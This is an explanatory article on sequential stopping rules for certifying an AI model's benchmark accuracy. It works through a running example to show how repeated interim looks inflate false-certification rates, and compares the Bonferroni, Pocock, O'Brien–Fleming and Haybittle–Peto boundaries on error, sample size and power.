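# Sequential stopping rules for certifying model accuracy

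## What it means to certify a model's accuracy

A benchmark is a collection of test items, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix, that evaluators use to measure how often an AI model gets them right. Evaluators usually run every item and report the share of correct answers. They could instead run the items in batches, check the tally after each batch and stop once the result looks clear. A sequential stopping rule, fixed in advance, determines from the results so far whether to stop or continue. Statisticians developed much of the theory in the 1940s for inspecting wartime factory output, and medical researchers later adopted it for clinical trials. AI evaluators have started using it recently, mostly because their tests have become expensive.

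Certifying a model's accuracy means making a claim about its true accuracy, such as "above 80%", using a procedure whose chance of producing a wrong claim is no higher than a limit the evaluator set beforehand. If the limit is 2.5%, a model whose true accuracy is 80% or lower has at most a 2.5% chance of being certified as above 80%. This guarantee applies to the procedure rather than to any single certificate, which is either right or wrong, and nobody can tell which from the certificate alone.

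This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If a developer submits a hundred models whose true accuracy is exactly 80%, two or three will probably pass, and their certificates will all be wrong.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats certification as a hypothesis test. The evaluator assumes that the model fails too often, and certifies it only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption. A false certification, or type I error, declares that accuracy exceeds the threshold when it does not, and could put an unsafe model into use. A type II error withholds certification from a good model. The evaluator sets an error allowance, alpha, which is the highest probability of false certification they will accept over the whole evaluation.

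### Accuracy on which items?

"True accuracy" can mean accuracy on the item pool, which is the finite set of items from which the evaluation draws, or accuracy on the wider population of tasks that the pool is supposed to sample. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

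Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same item, and an evaluator runs it on all 1,000 items in the pool and counts 801 correct answers. Its accuracy on the pool is then 80.1%, with no uncertainty. The evaluator still doesn't know whether the model would get more than 80% of fresh items of the same kind right, because another 1,000 items could easily produce 790 correct answers. If the model's answers vary from run to run, some uncertainty remains about its accuracy on the pool too. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for which items happened to be in the benchmark. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

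Evaluating more of the pool does not reduce this second kind of luck. For this reason, *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating models on a fixed pool, splits the error allowance in two. One part covers the gap between the items evaluated so far and the whole pool, and the other covers the gap between the pool and the population. For a given allowance, the bound on the second gap depends only on the size of the pool. This worst-case bound is about 4.7 percentage points in either direction for 1,000 items and an allowance of 2.5%. An evaluator who relied on it could run every item and still be unable to state population accuracy to within three points.

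Most people who want a certificate care about tasks the model has not yet been given. From here on, "accuracy" therefore means population accuracy, the model's accuracy over the whole population of tasks, and we treat the test items as random draws from that population. Real benchmarks may not satisfy this assumption.

### From a tally to a test

If an item is drawn at random from the population, the model answers it correctly with probability p, the population accuracy. Some items are harder than others, but p is an average over all of them. If the draws are independent, the number of correct answers out of n follows the binomial distribution, just like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

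The observed accuracy then varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), known as the standard error. For a model that is 80% accurate, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points after 200 items and 1.3 points after 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

The z statistic expresses how far the observed accuracy p̂ lies above the threshold p₀, counted in standard errors:

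z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Factory inspectors have long used the same arithmetic. *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a page of NIST's statistics handbook, gives an example in which 26 of 200 silicon wafers are defective, from a process that used to spoil at most 10%. The observed rate is 13% and z is 1.41. At a 5% significance level z would have to reach 1.645, so the inspector can't conclude that the process has got worse.

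That test is one-sided, as is certification, because only a deviation in one direction counts as evidence. With an allowance of 2.5%, z has to reach 1.96, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.5% of the time. The calculation only needs to cover a model exactly at the threshold, because a worse model is less likely to score high enough to be falsely certified.

A confidence interval gives the same information as the test in another form. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed accuracy to 1.96 above it. Its coverage, meaning the proportion of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true accuracy, should be 95%, with the misses split between the two ends. An evaluator can therefore certify the model when the lower end is above the threshold. The two methods agree exactly if the evaluator builds the interval from the test, by collecting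 every threshold that the test would not reject. NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives the resulting formula, called the Wilson interval.

All of this relies on the normal approximation to the binomial. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of items but gives poor error bars below a few hundred. For right-or-wrong scores, it is easy to compute the binomial probabilities directly instead.

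### The running example, with one look

Suppose an evaluator wants to certify that a model's accuracy exceeds 80%. The evaluator has up to 1,000 items, may check the results after every 200, and must keep the chance of wrongly certifying the model to at most 2.5%. Each check at which the evaluation may stop is called a look (an interim analysis in clinical trials), so this plan has five looks. The simplest solution is to skip the first four and look only after running all 1,000 items.

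The evaluator should require at least 825 correct answers out of 1,000. If true accuracy is exactly 80%, the binomial distribution gives a 2.499% chance of 825 or more correct answers, just under the 2.5% limit, and a 3.0% chance of 824 or more, which is too high. (A normal approximation with the usual continuity correction gives a cut-off of 826.) A model must therefore score at least 82.5% on the test to be certified as "above 80%", and the extra 2.5 points limit the chance that it passes by luck.

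A good model can miss that mark. Power is the probability of certifying a model whose true accuracy exceeds the threshold by a stated amount, and with this cut-off it depends steeply on how good the model really is:

| True accuracy | Chance of certification |
|---|---|
| 79% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 2.5% |
| 81% | 12% |
| 82% | 36% |
| 83% | 68% |
| 84% | 91% |
| 85% | 99% |

A model with 82% accuracy meets the threshold but will usually fail certification, so failing is poor evidence that a model is below the threshold.

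For a model at 85%, on the other hand, 1,000 items are more than the job requires. Suppose the evaluator would settle for 90% power at that level. The sample-size formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required* combines the cut-off for the allowance (1.96) with the corresponding figure for 90% power (1.282):

n = [(1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 1.282 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 617

The figure of 617 items comes from the normal approximation. Under the binomial distribution, the power with 617 items is closer to 89%, and the handbook's continuity correction raises the number of items to 637. With either number, the evaluator could use more than a third fewer items, provided they knew beforehand that the model's accuracy was 85%.

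*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) largely introduced this fixed-sample approach to language-model evaluation, a field that mostly reported scores without error bars. The paper covers standard errors, comparisons between models and sample-size calculations.

### Threshold, margin or comparison

The running example concerns a threshold, but an evaluator may instead want to estimate accuracy to within a margin, such as two points, or determine which of two models is better. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald et al., 2026) provides different stopping rules for these aims, while *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) treats the threshold and the margin as the two common goals.

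Certifying that a model's accuracy exceeds a threshold and estimating that accuracy to a given precision can require very different amounts of data. A model with 95% accuracy will nearly always clear an 80% threshold within 200 items, but estimating its accuracy to within one point takes about 1,800. For a model with 80.5% accuracy, certifying that it exceeds the threshold takes more data. About 965 items are enough to estimate its accuracy to within 2.5 points, while a 90% chance of certifying it as above 80% would require about 67,000.

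When two models are tested on the same items, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose two models near 80% accuracy differ in this way on 100 of 1,000 items, with the first right on 60 of those and the second on 40. The difference in accuracy is two points and its standard error is about one point, so z is about 2. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 1,000 items, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points, and the same difference would have given a z of only about 1.1.

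In each case the number of items needed depends on the accuracies the evaluator is trying to measure, so a sample size fixed in advance has to be a guess.

### The case for stopping early

Guessing high was inexpensive when an item was a multiple-choice question, but it is more expensive now that an item may be an hour's work for an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps). *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what a single pass over several agent benchmarks cost in June 2026. Running each of three frontier models on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935. Running one of them on the 517 tasks of the benchmark's multimodal version cost $2,270. A team tuning an agent may repeat such a pass dozens of times. For a whole leaderboard, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost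 of 21,730 agent runs at about $40,000.

Harder tasks cost far more each. The two most expensive models in *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive simulations from videos, cost about $14 per task. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which covers long AI research and development tasks, the mean cost per task ranged from $3.90 to $89.90, depending on the model. At those prices, the 1,000 items in the running example would cost from about $4,000 to $90,000, and stopping after 400 would save 60%.

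Then someone has to grade the answers. Human graders are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use another model as the judge. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, more than 10,000 grading queries to a cheap model cost under $50, while running the agent cost about $50 with one of the two models billed by usage and about $150 with the other. Cheap judges make mistakes, though, and the method of Feng and colleagues still needs human-graded answers to measure how often they do. Early stopping saves the most where each item needs a costly run, a human grader or both.

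The outcome is often clear long before the end. If a model gets 180 of the first 200 items right, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score that well only about once in ten thousand evaluations. If it gets 120 right, it would need 705 of the remaining 800 to reach the cut-off, or 88%, after getting only 60% right so far. In either case, it is hard to justify evaluating the other 800 items.

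The cut-off of 825 limits the chance of false certification to 2.5% only if the evaluator looks at the results once. Each further look is another chance for a model that isn't accurate enough to be certified by luck. How should the evaluator set the rule for all five looks so that the chance of false certification over the whole evaluation stays within 2.5%? And how many extra items would this take, and how much power would be lost?

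## Why repeated looks raise the rate of false certification

The simplest way to use all five looks is to repeat the one-look test at each of them. After every 200 items, the evaluator computes z and certifies the model if z is at least 1.96. The cut-offs are 172 correct answers out of 200, 336 out of 400, 500 out of 600, 663 out of 800 and 825 out of 1,000. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 80% has at most a 2.5% chance of reaching any given cut-off, but about a 7% chance of reaching at least one of the five.

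Suppose such a model gets 168, 169, 158, 155 and 158 answers right in the five batches:

| Items so far | Correct so far | Observed accuracy | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 168 | 84.0% | 1.41 |
| 400 | 337 | 84.3% | 2.13 |
| 600 | 495 | 82.5% | 1.53 |
| 800 | 650 | 81.3% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 808 | 80.8% | 0.63 |

An evaluator who looks only at the end sees 808 correct answers, 17 fewer than the 825 needed, and refuses the certificate. If the evaluator instead checks after every batch, they stop at 400 items and certify the model before its score falls.

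Unlucky early results don't offset lucky ones, because the evaluation continues after a z below the cut-off but ends with a pass once z reaches it. The model therefore passes if the highest of its five z values reaches 1.96, and the highest is often well above the last.

### Two looks, worked through

The simplest case has two looks, for example after 500 and 1,000 items. For a model whose accuracy is exactly at the threshold, z at each look approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The two values are correlated because the second look includes all the data from the first.

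The size of the correlation follows from the model's surplus, meaning its number of correct answers minus 80% of the items so far. After n items the surplus has a variance of 0.16n (that is, 0.8 × 0.2 × n). The surplus at a later look, after t items, equals the surplus at the earlier look, after s items, plus whatever the new items add. Since the new items are independent of the old ones, the covariance of the two surpluses is just the variance of the earlier one, 0.16s. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

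correlation = 0.16s / √(0.16s × 0.16t) = √(s/t)

The correlation between looks at 500 and 1,000 items is √0.5, or 0.71. In the running example, the correlation with the final look is 0.45 for the look at 200 items and 0.89 for the look at 800. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture notes on clinical trials, gives the same formula and points out that it holds for many kinds of test in large samples.

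Most published figures are for a two-sided test at the 5% level, in which a deviation of 1.96 standard errors in either direction counts as significant. The chance that at least one of two looks is significant is

5% + 5% − (chance that both are)

The chance that at least one of the two looks is significant lies between 5% and 9.75%, because the looks share some of their data. It would be 5% if they shared all their data, since they would always agree. If they shared none, both would be significant 0.25% of the time, and the chance would be 5% + 5% − 0.25% = 9.75%.

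The final z equals (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2, where Z₁ comes from the first 500 items and Z₂ from the second 500. When the first look gives a false alarm on the high side, Z₁ averages about 2.3. Z₂ is independent of Z₁ and averages zero, so the final z averages about 1.65, which is below the cut-off. Only about 34% of first-look false alarms are still significant at the final look. Both looks are therefore significant about 1.7% of the time (34% of 5%), and the total false alarm rate is 5% + 5% − 1.7% = 8.3%.

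Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, sets out the four possible outcomes for website experiments that compare two versions of a page. With the probabilities from the case above, they are:

| Halfway look | Final look | Chance | Verdict if only the final look counts | Verdict if the first significant look ends the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Significant | 1.7% | Wrong | Wrong |
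| Significant | Not significant | 3.3% | Right | Wrong |
| Not significant | Significant | 3.3% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Not significant | Not significant | 91.7% | Right | Right |

Stopping early changes the verdict only in the second row, from right to wrong. There, the evaluator stops on a false alarm that would have disappeared if they had waited.

The error rate also depends on the spacing of the looks. SISCER gives the example of one look after 10 observations and another after 10,000. The first 10 are such a small part of the 10,000 that the two results are almost independent, and the error rate comes close to 9.75%.

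### From two looks to a thousand

In 1940 the mathematician William Feller suggested that some impressive results in card-guessing experiments on extrasensory perception might have come from stopping at a favourable moment. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated the size of this effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). Lakens's *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, cites their figures for 5, 100 and 1,000 looks. SISCER gives the figures for up to 20 looks, and *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figure for 50. In the table below, the two columns for evenly spaced looks describe tests on accumulating data, and the column for independent looks shows what would happen if every look used entirely new data.

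| Looks | Two-sided 5% test, evenly spaced looks | Two-sided 5% test, independent looks | One-sided 2.5% test, evenly spaced looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% | 12.4% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% | about 16% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% | about 19% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | almost 100% | over 26% |

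The last column is the one that applies to certification. A two-sided 5% test amounts to two one-sided 2.5% tests, and only the one for high results can produce a false certificate. With a handful of looks, hardly any evaluation crosses the upper cut-off at one look and the lower cut-off at another, so the one-sided rate is almost exactly half the two-sided one. (With hundreds of looks some evaluations do cross both, and the one-sided rate is then somewhat more than half.)

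For a model with an accuracy of exactly 80%, five looks, each with a cut-off of 1.96, raise the chance of false certification from 2.5% to about 7%. The exact figure for the running example is a little lower than the table's 7.1%, because the cut-offs must be whole numbers of correct answers, and for most of them the chance of passing at a single look is slightly below 2.5%.

Clearly worse models are also more likely to pass at early looks. A model with a true accuracy of 79% has about a 0.8% chance of reaching 172 out of 200, compared with a 0.3% chance of reaching 825 out of 1,000, because chance can more easily make up for a one-point shortfall when there are fewer items.

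Each additional look raises the rate of false certification by less than the one before. Going from one look to five adds about nine percentage points to the two-sided rate, and going from five to ten adds about five more. The results at evenly spaced looks become more correlated as data accumulate, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. The correlation rises from 0.71 between the first and second looks to 0.95 between the ninth and tenth.

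In 1974, McPherson explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), writing for the James Lind Library, credit the note with presenting in two simple tables what earlier work had obscured with mathematics. The first table showed that testing accumulating data ten times at a nominal 5% level raises the overall error rate to nearly 20%. The second showed that requiring significance at the 1.07% level at each of the ten looks brings the overall rate back to 5%. For a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the equivalent is about 0.54% per look. Dividing 5% equally among ten looks would give a stricter level of 0.5%, and McPherson's level can be about twice that because the looks share so much data. Later group-sequential methods distribute the allowed error over the looks in other ways.

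Pocock reported a survey of cancer trials registered between 1972 and 1975. Of 40 investigators, 33 had analysed their results while the trial was still running, usually every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock wrote that naive repeated testing gave an unscrupulous investigator "ample scope to demonstrate some significant advance in the treatment of cancer".

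Pocock also took data from a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma and calculated what five evenly spaced analyses would have found. The z statistics for the difference between the treatments would have been 1.28, 0.96, 0.20, 1.80 and 2.06. An investigator using the ordinary cut-off would have declared one treatment better at the fifth look. But five such looks would produce a significant difference 14% of the time even if the treatments were equally good, and Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

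### What simulations find

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulates a school district testing a reading app. The district randomly assigns pupils to use the app or not, compares average reading scores after every 10 pupils per group, and stops at the first look where the two-sided p-value is below 0.05 (|z| > 1.96). It gives up after 1,000 pupils per group, or 100 looks. In 20,000 simulated runs with an app that had no effect, the district wrongly declared an effect in 37.6% of runs, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end.

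Many of the false positives came early. After ten looks, with 100 pupils per group and a tenth of the data collected, 19.5% of the studies had already ended in a false positive, close to the classical figure of 19.3%. Ten looks spread evenly over 1,000 pupils per group would have given about the same rate, since the correlations between looks depend only on the ratios of the sample sizes. Larger batches therefore don't reduce the inflation from a given number of evenly spaced looks. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports a similar rate, 19%, in a simulation of 10,000 trials with ten looks at 30 patients each.

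Miller gives a lower figure for what seems to be a more extreme case. If a website tests its results after every visitor, up to 150 visitors, and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, it has a 26.1% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated the right-or-wrong case from the 1969 paper and found almost the same rate after 150 observations, 26%, up from 17% after 50 and 23% after 100.

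The 150 looks here do less harm than the 100 in the reading study because each observation is a yes or a no. With a true rate of 50%, even five identical results in a row are not significant at the 5% level, so the first five looks cannot produce a false positive. For some time after that, the chance of a false positive at a single look is often much less than 5%, because the cut-off must be a whole number. An evaluator who tests after every benchmark item gets some of the same protection, but it is unreliable with batches of 200, where whole-number cut-offs bring that chance much closer to 5%.

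AI leaderboards have a similar problem. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. They used existing methods that give each model a range of possible ranks. When the ranges are computed once, the chance that any of them is wrong should be at most 5%. Over the 200 looks, at least one range was wrong at some point in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the method.

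### With no limit on the number of looks

If the evaluator can keep adding items indefinitely and certifies as soon as z reaches 1.96, a model with exactly 80% accuracy will eventually pass with probability one.

A theorem from the 1920s called the law of the iterated logarithm describes how far z wanders. For a model exactly at the threshold, the peaks of z grow in line with the curve

√(2 ln ln n)

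where n is the number of items so far and ln is the natural logarithm. More exactly, with probability one, z keeps returning to any fixed fraction of this curve below the whole of it, however long the evaluation has already run. The curve has no upper limit, so sooner or later z passes any fixed cut-off, whether that is 1.96, 3 or 10.

The correlation formula helps explain this. If we look only at 1,000 items, 100,000 items, 10 million items and so on, multiplying the number of items by 100 each time, neighbouring looks have a correlation of just 0.1. Each look therefore gives the model a nearly independent 2.5% chance of passing, so if the looks continue indefinitely, the model will eventually pass.

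It also explains why the process is so slow, since each of those chances requires a hundred times as many items as the one before. The curve is at 1.97 after 1,000 items, 2.29 after a million and 2.46 after a billion, and it doesn't reach 3 until about 10³⁹ items. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics (2014)* calls the problem "sampling to a foregone conclusion" and quotes the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a statistician who cheats by stopping at a suitable moment and claiming to have a train to catch. He remarked that to be reasonably sure of a three-sigma result (a z of 3), the statistician would have to go on sampling for billions of years.

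Good's point is fair for a cut-off of 3, but it is much weaker at 1.96, where a thousand evenly spaced looks already produce a two-sided false alarm more than half the time.

The theorem applies only to a model exactly at the threshold. For a model at 79%, z drifts downwards as items accumulate, averaging about −0.8 after 1,000 items and −7.9 after 100,000. Such a model may pass at an early look, but its chances fade if it doesn't, so unlimited looks don't eventually let every bad model through. They do remove any guarantee that covers models at the threshold, and enough looks also weaken the guarantee for models only slightly below it. To keep the error rate limited over an endless evaluation, the cut-off for z has to rise as items accumulate.

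### Which looks count

Looking at the results does no harm by itself. Miller says that peeking is fine for anyone who can resist stopping early, though he suspects that few people can. If an evaluator checks the tally after every item but always runs all 1,000 items and decides on the final count alone, the chance of false certification stays at 2.5%.

A look that can only end the evaluation with a refusal also does not raise the chance of false certification. Stopping an unpromising evaluation after 400 items removes some of the model's later opportunities to pass by luck. Such looks do reduce power, because a good model that starts badly may be refused.

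A look at the results raises the rate of false certification when it can lead to a certificate that the planned evaluation would not have given. This can most obviously happen when evaluators stop early, but it can also happen when they extend an evaluation that has already finished.

Suppose the evaluator plans a single look at 1,000 items, and the model gets 823 right, two short of the cut-off. Running another 500 items turns this into a two-look plan, with looks at 1,000 and 1,500 items. If the evaluator would do this whenever the first result falls between 821 and 824, and uses a cut-off of 1.96 again at 1,500, the chance of false certification rises from 2.5% to about 3.0%. If they would extend every failed evaluation, it rises to nearly 4%. The increases are fairly small because the two looks share two-thirds of their data. They grow if the evaluator allows a second extension and then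 a third, and with no limit on extensions, the law of the iterated logarithm applies again.

Researchers often regard adding data after a disappointing result as good practice. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* describes experimenters who add participants and test again, thinking of it as a legitimate way to increase power. It does increase power, as *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* also points out, because extending a study gives it another chance to detect real effects. But that paper also cites simulations in which researchers tested after 10 observations and, as long as the result was not significant, added 10 more and tested again, up to four times. The error rate reached 14.3%, practically the same as for five planned looks at an uncorrected cut-off, since the calculation is the same whether or not the looks were planned.

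A plan to extend the evaluation raises the error rate even if the extension never happens. If an evaluator certifies a model after 1,000 items but would have run 500 more had it narrowly missed, the procedure's error rate is still about 3%, because that rate is an average over every way the evaluation could have gone. Many Bayesian statisticians object that plans nobody carried out should have no bearing on the evidence, but a limit on how often a procedure goes wrong has to account for those plans.

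Uncounted looks are hard to detect from outside. A published score based on 1,500 items looks the same whether the evaluator chose 1,500 at the start or added 500 after narrowly missing the threshold at 1,000. Evaluators have a reason to make such adjustments when evaluations are costly, and Khosravi and Huo describe some who cut a run short when the ranking seems clear and extend it only when two models seem close. McPherson's 1.07% level is correct for ten looks but too lenient for twenty, so he asked researchers to state the number and timing of their looks in the trial protocol, before any results came in.

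## Group-sequential tests with a planned number of looks

An evaluator who fixes the looks in advance can raise the cut-offs just enough to keep the overall chance of false certification within the allowance. Statisticians call this a group-sequential test, and the cut-offs, one for each look, form its boundary. Such tests are routine in medicine. For example, the trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine had five planned analyses, according to *Sequential Analysis*. The standard boundaries differ mainly in how much of the allowance they use at the early looks.

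### Bonferroni: dividing the allowance equally

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowance by the number of looks. With five looks and an allowance of 2.5%, each look gets 0.5%, and z has to reach 2.576 instead of 1.96. The chance that at least one of five events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the overall error rate stays within 2.5% however strongly the looks are correlated.

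The sum counts some evaluations more than once, though. A lucky model that reaches the cut-off at 400 items will often still be above it at 600, but an evaluator can only certify it wrongly once. With five evenly spaced looks, the true rate of false certification is about 1.65%, so a third of the allowance goes unused. The cut-offs are higher than they need to be, which reduces the test's power. The documentation of the statistics package Stata calls the correction "overly conservative" for this reason.

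### Pocock: the same cut-off at every look

In 1977, Stuart Pocock kept the idea of a single cut-off for all looks but took the overlap between them into account. With two looks, the cut-off c has to satisfy

P(Z₁ ≥ c) + P(Z₁ < c and Z₂ ≥ c) = 2.5%

The first term is the chance of a false certificate at the first look. The second is the chance that the model fails the first look and then passes the second. For looks at 500 and 1,000 items, the solution is c = 2.178. The first term is then 1.47% and the second is 1.03%, which add up to the 2.5% allowance. Bonferroni's cut-off for two looks would be 2.241.

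For more looks, the same calculation goes in steps. Take a model whose accuracy is exactly 80% and list the chance of every possible score after 200 items. The chances of all scores at or above the cut-off add up to the risk of a false certificate at the first look. Strike those scores from the list, since those evaluations have stopped, and combine each remaining score with every possible result on the next 200 items. This gives the distribution of scores at 400 items among evaluations that are still running. Repeat until 1,000 items, add up the five risks, and adjust c until the total is 2.5%. (Statisticians usually do this with the normal distribution and numerical integration, but a computer can do it just as well with binomial probabilities.)

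For five looks, c is 2.413. Successive looks use about 0.79, 0.59, 0.45, 0.37 and 0.30 percentage points of the allowance. The shares shrink because a model that could pass a later look by luck has often already passed an earlier one.

Published tables agree with this constant. Pocock's test with five looks requires a two-sided p-value below 0.0158 at each look. Half of that is 0.0079, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.413.

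### O'Brien–Fleming: strict early, lenient late

Pocock's boundary has two drawbacks, according to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*. It makes stopping early fairly easy, which some statisticians find unconvincing. At the final look, it can also fail a model that an ordinary test would pass, which the model's developer may find hard to accept. In the running example, a model that gets 828 of 1,000 items right would pass an ordinary test, which requires 825, but fail under Pocock's boundary, which requires 831.

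Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that starts very high and comes down. At look k out of K, z has to reach

c × √(K/k)

For five looks, c is 2.040, so the cut-offs are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. A table in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) gives the same five values, along with Pocock's cut-off of 2.41.

Under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the model passes at the first look where its surplus (its correct answers minus 80% of the items so far) reaches 25.8, or 26 in whole answers. This threshold is the same whether the look comes after 200 items or 1,000. A surplus of 26 is nearly impossible to get by luck in 200 items but much less remarkable in 1,000, so the boundary requires a much higher z at early looks.

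A flat bar also makes the calculation easy for an evaluator who looks after every item. Once a model at exactly 80% reaches the bar, its surplus is about equally likely to finish above or below it. The chance of ever reaching the bar is therefore about twice the chance of finishing above it. To keep the chance of reaching the bar at 2.5%, the chance of finishing above it has to be 1.25%, which puts the bar at 2.241 standard errors, or a surplus of about 28.4. So going from five looks to a thousand raises the bar by fewer than three correct answers.

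Lan and DeMets point out that Pocock's constant has no such limit, because of the law of the iterated logarithm. An evaluator who wants a constant cut-off has to restrict the number of looks or delay the first one.

### Haybittle–Peto: one very strict cut-off until the end

John Haybittle and Richard Peto suggested a rule in the 1970s that needs almost no calculation. The trial stops early only for an overwhelming result, and the final analysis uses the ordinary cut-off or one close to it. Versions of the rule set different thresholds for stopping early. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives a two-sided p-value of 0.001 (z = 3.29). *Sequential Analysis* uses a z of 3 and raises the final cut-off slightly, to 1.975 for three looks. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give a z of 3.5 as an example.

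The rule keeps only approximately to the 2.5% allowance if the last look uses the ordinary cut-off. In the running example, that cut-off is 825, which uses almost the whole allowance, and four early looks at a threshold of 3.29 could add as much as 0.2%. Raising the final cut-off to 826 reduces the last look's contribution to 2.06%, so by Bonferroni's argument the total is below 2.3%.

### The running example under each boundary

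The accuracy a model needs at a look after n items is

80% + (cut-off for z) × √(0.16/n)

The table gives this accuracy and, in brackets, the number of correct answers it requires. The Haybittle–Peto column uses 3.29 for the early looks and 826 correct answers for the last look.

| Items | Bonferroni | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87.3% (175) | 86.8% (174) | 92.9% (186) | 89.3% (179) |
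| 400 | 85.2% (341) | 84.8% (340) | 86.5% (346) | 86.6% (347) |
| 600 | 84.2% (506) | 83.9% (504) | 84.3% (506) | 85.4% (513) |
| 800 | 83.6% (670) | 83.4% (668) | 83.2% (666) | 84.7% (678) |
| 1,000 | 83.3% (833) | 83.1% (831) | 82.6% (826) | 82.6% (826) |

These cut-offs come from the normal approximation, which is least reliable at the first look. At that look, Pocock's boundary should give a model with exactly 80% accuracy a 0.79% chance of passing. The binomial distribution gives a 0.64% chance of 174 or more correct answers out of 200, so the boundary is safe. Lowering the requirement to 173 would raise the chance to 1.10%, which is too high. For the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the approximation puts the chance of 186 or more correct answers at about one in 400,000, while the exact figure is about one in four million. Both are so small that the difference does not matter in practice.

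Rounding the cut-offs up to whole answers and the slight skew of the binomial distribution both lower the false certification rate here. With the whole-number cut-offs in the table, Pocock's boundary has an overall false certification rate of a little over 2%. To use the rest of the allowance, an evaluator could run the step-by-step calculation with binomial probabilities and lower one or two of the cut-offs by one answer.

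In the first row, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary would keep an evaluation going after 180 correct answers out of 200, a score that a model at exactly 80% almost never gets. To avoid this problem, Lan and DeMets suggested never requiring a z above 3.5. In their example, with an allowance of 5%, this lowers the first cut-off from 4.23 to 3.50, raises the second from 2.89 to 2.91, and leaves the others unchanged. In the running example, the cap would let a model with 180 out of 200 pass at once, which is well worth having if each item costs tens of dollars.

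### What each boundary costs

A sequential test has two sample sizes. The maximum is what the evaluator has to budget for, and the expected size is the average over many evaluations. With the maximum fixed at 1,000 items, each boundary gives approximately these results:

| | Average items at 80% true accuracy | At 83% | At 85% | At 90% | Chance of certification at 83% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
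| One look at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 68% | 99% |
| Pocock | 990 | 800 | 500 | 210 | 55% | 96% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 1,000 | 860 | 630 | 380 | 67% | 98% |
| Haybittle–Peto | 1,000 | 960 | 750 | 270 | 65% | 98% |

Pocock's boundary saves the most items when the model is good, but a model at 83% loses 13 points of power. With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the same model loses about one point, and the test still saves 14% of the items on average. O'Brien–Fleming seems a better default when the evaluator expects a close result. Pocock's boundary makes more sense when most candidates are far from the threshold and each item is expensive. None of the three saves much on a model at 80%, because they all stop early only to certify.

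An evaluator who can get more items may prefer to keep the power and raise the maximum sample size. Pocock's 1978 figures are for a comparison of two treatments with a two-sided 5% test and 90% power, but the ratios apply approximately here. Five looks require a maximum about 21% larger than a single-look trial, but the average is about 31% smaller if the treatment works as hoped. For a model at 85%, a single look needs 617 items, while five Pocock looks need at most about 745 and about 420 on average. The O'Brien–Fleming maximum is only about 3% larger than the single-look size, or roughly 635 items, because its last cut-off is so close to 1.96.

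*Sequential methods and trial protocols* compares the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for three looks. With Pocock's boundary, the maximum sample size is 15% above that of a single-look test, and the average is 28% below it. For O'Brien–Fleming, the figures are 2% above and 20% below.

Pocock's table also suggests how many looks are worth having:

| Looks | Maximum size | Average size if the treatment works as hoped |
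|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 110% | 78% |
| 3 | 115% | 72% |
| 5 | 121% | 69% |
| 10 | 127% | 67% |
| 20 | 133% | 67% |

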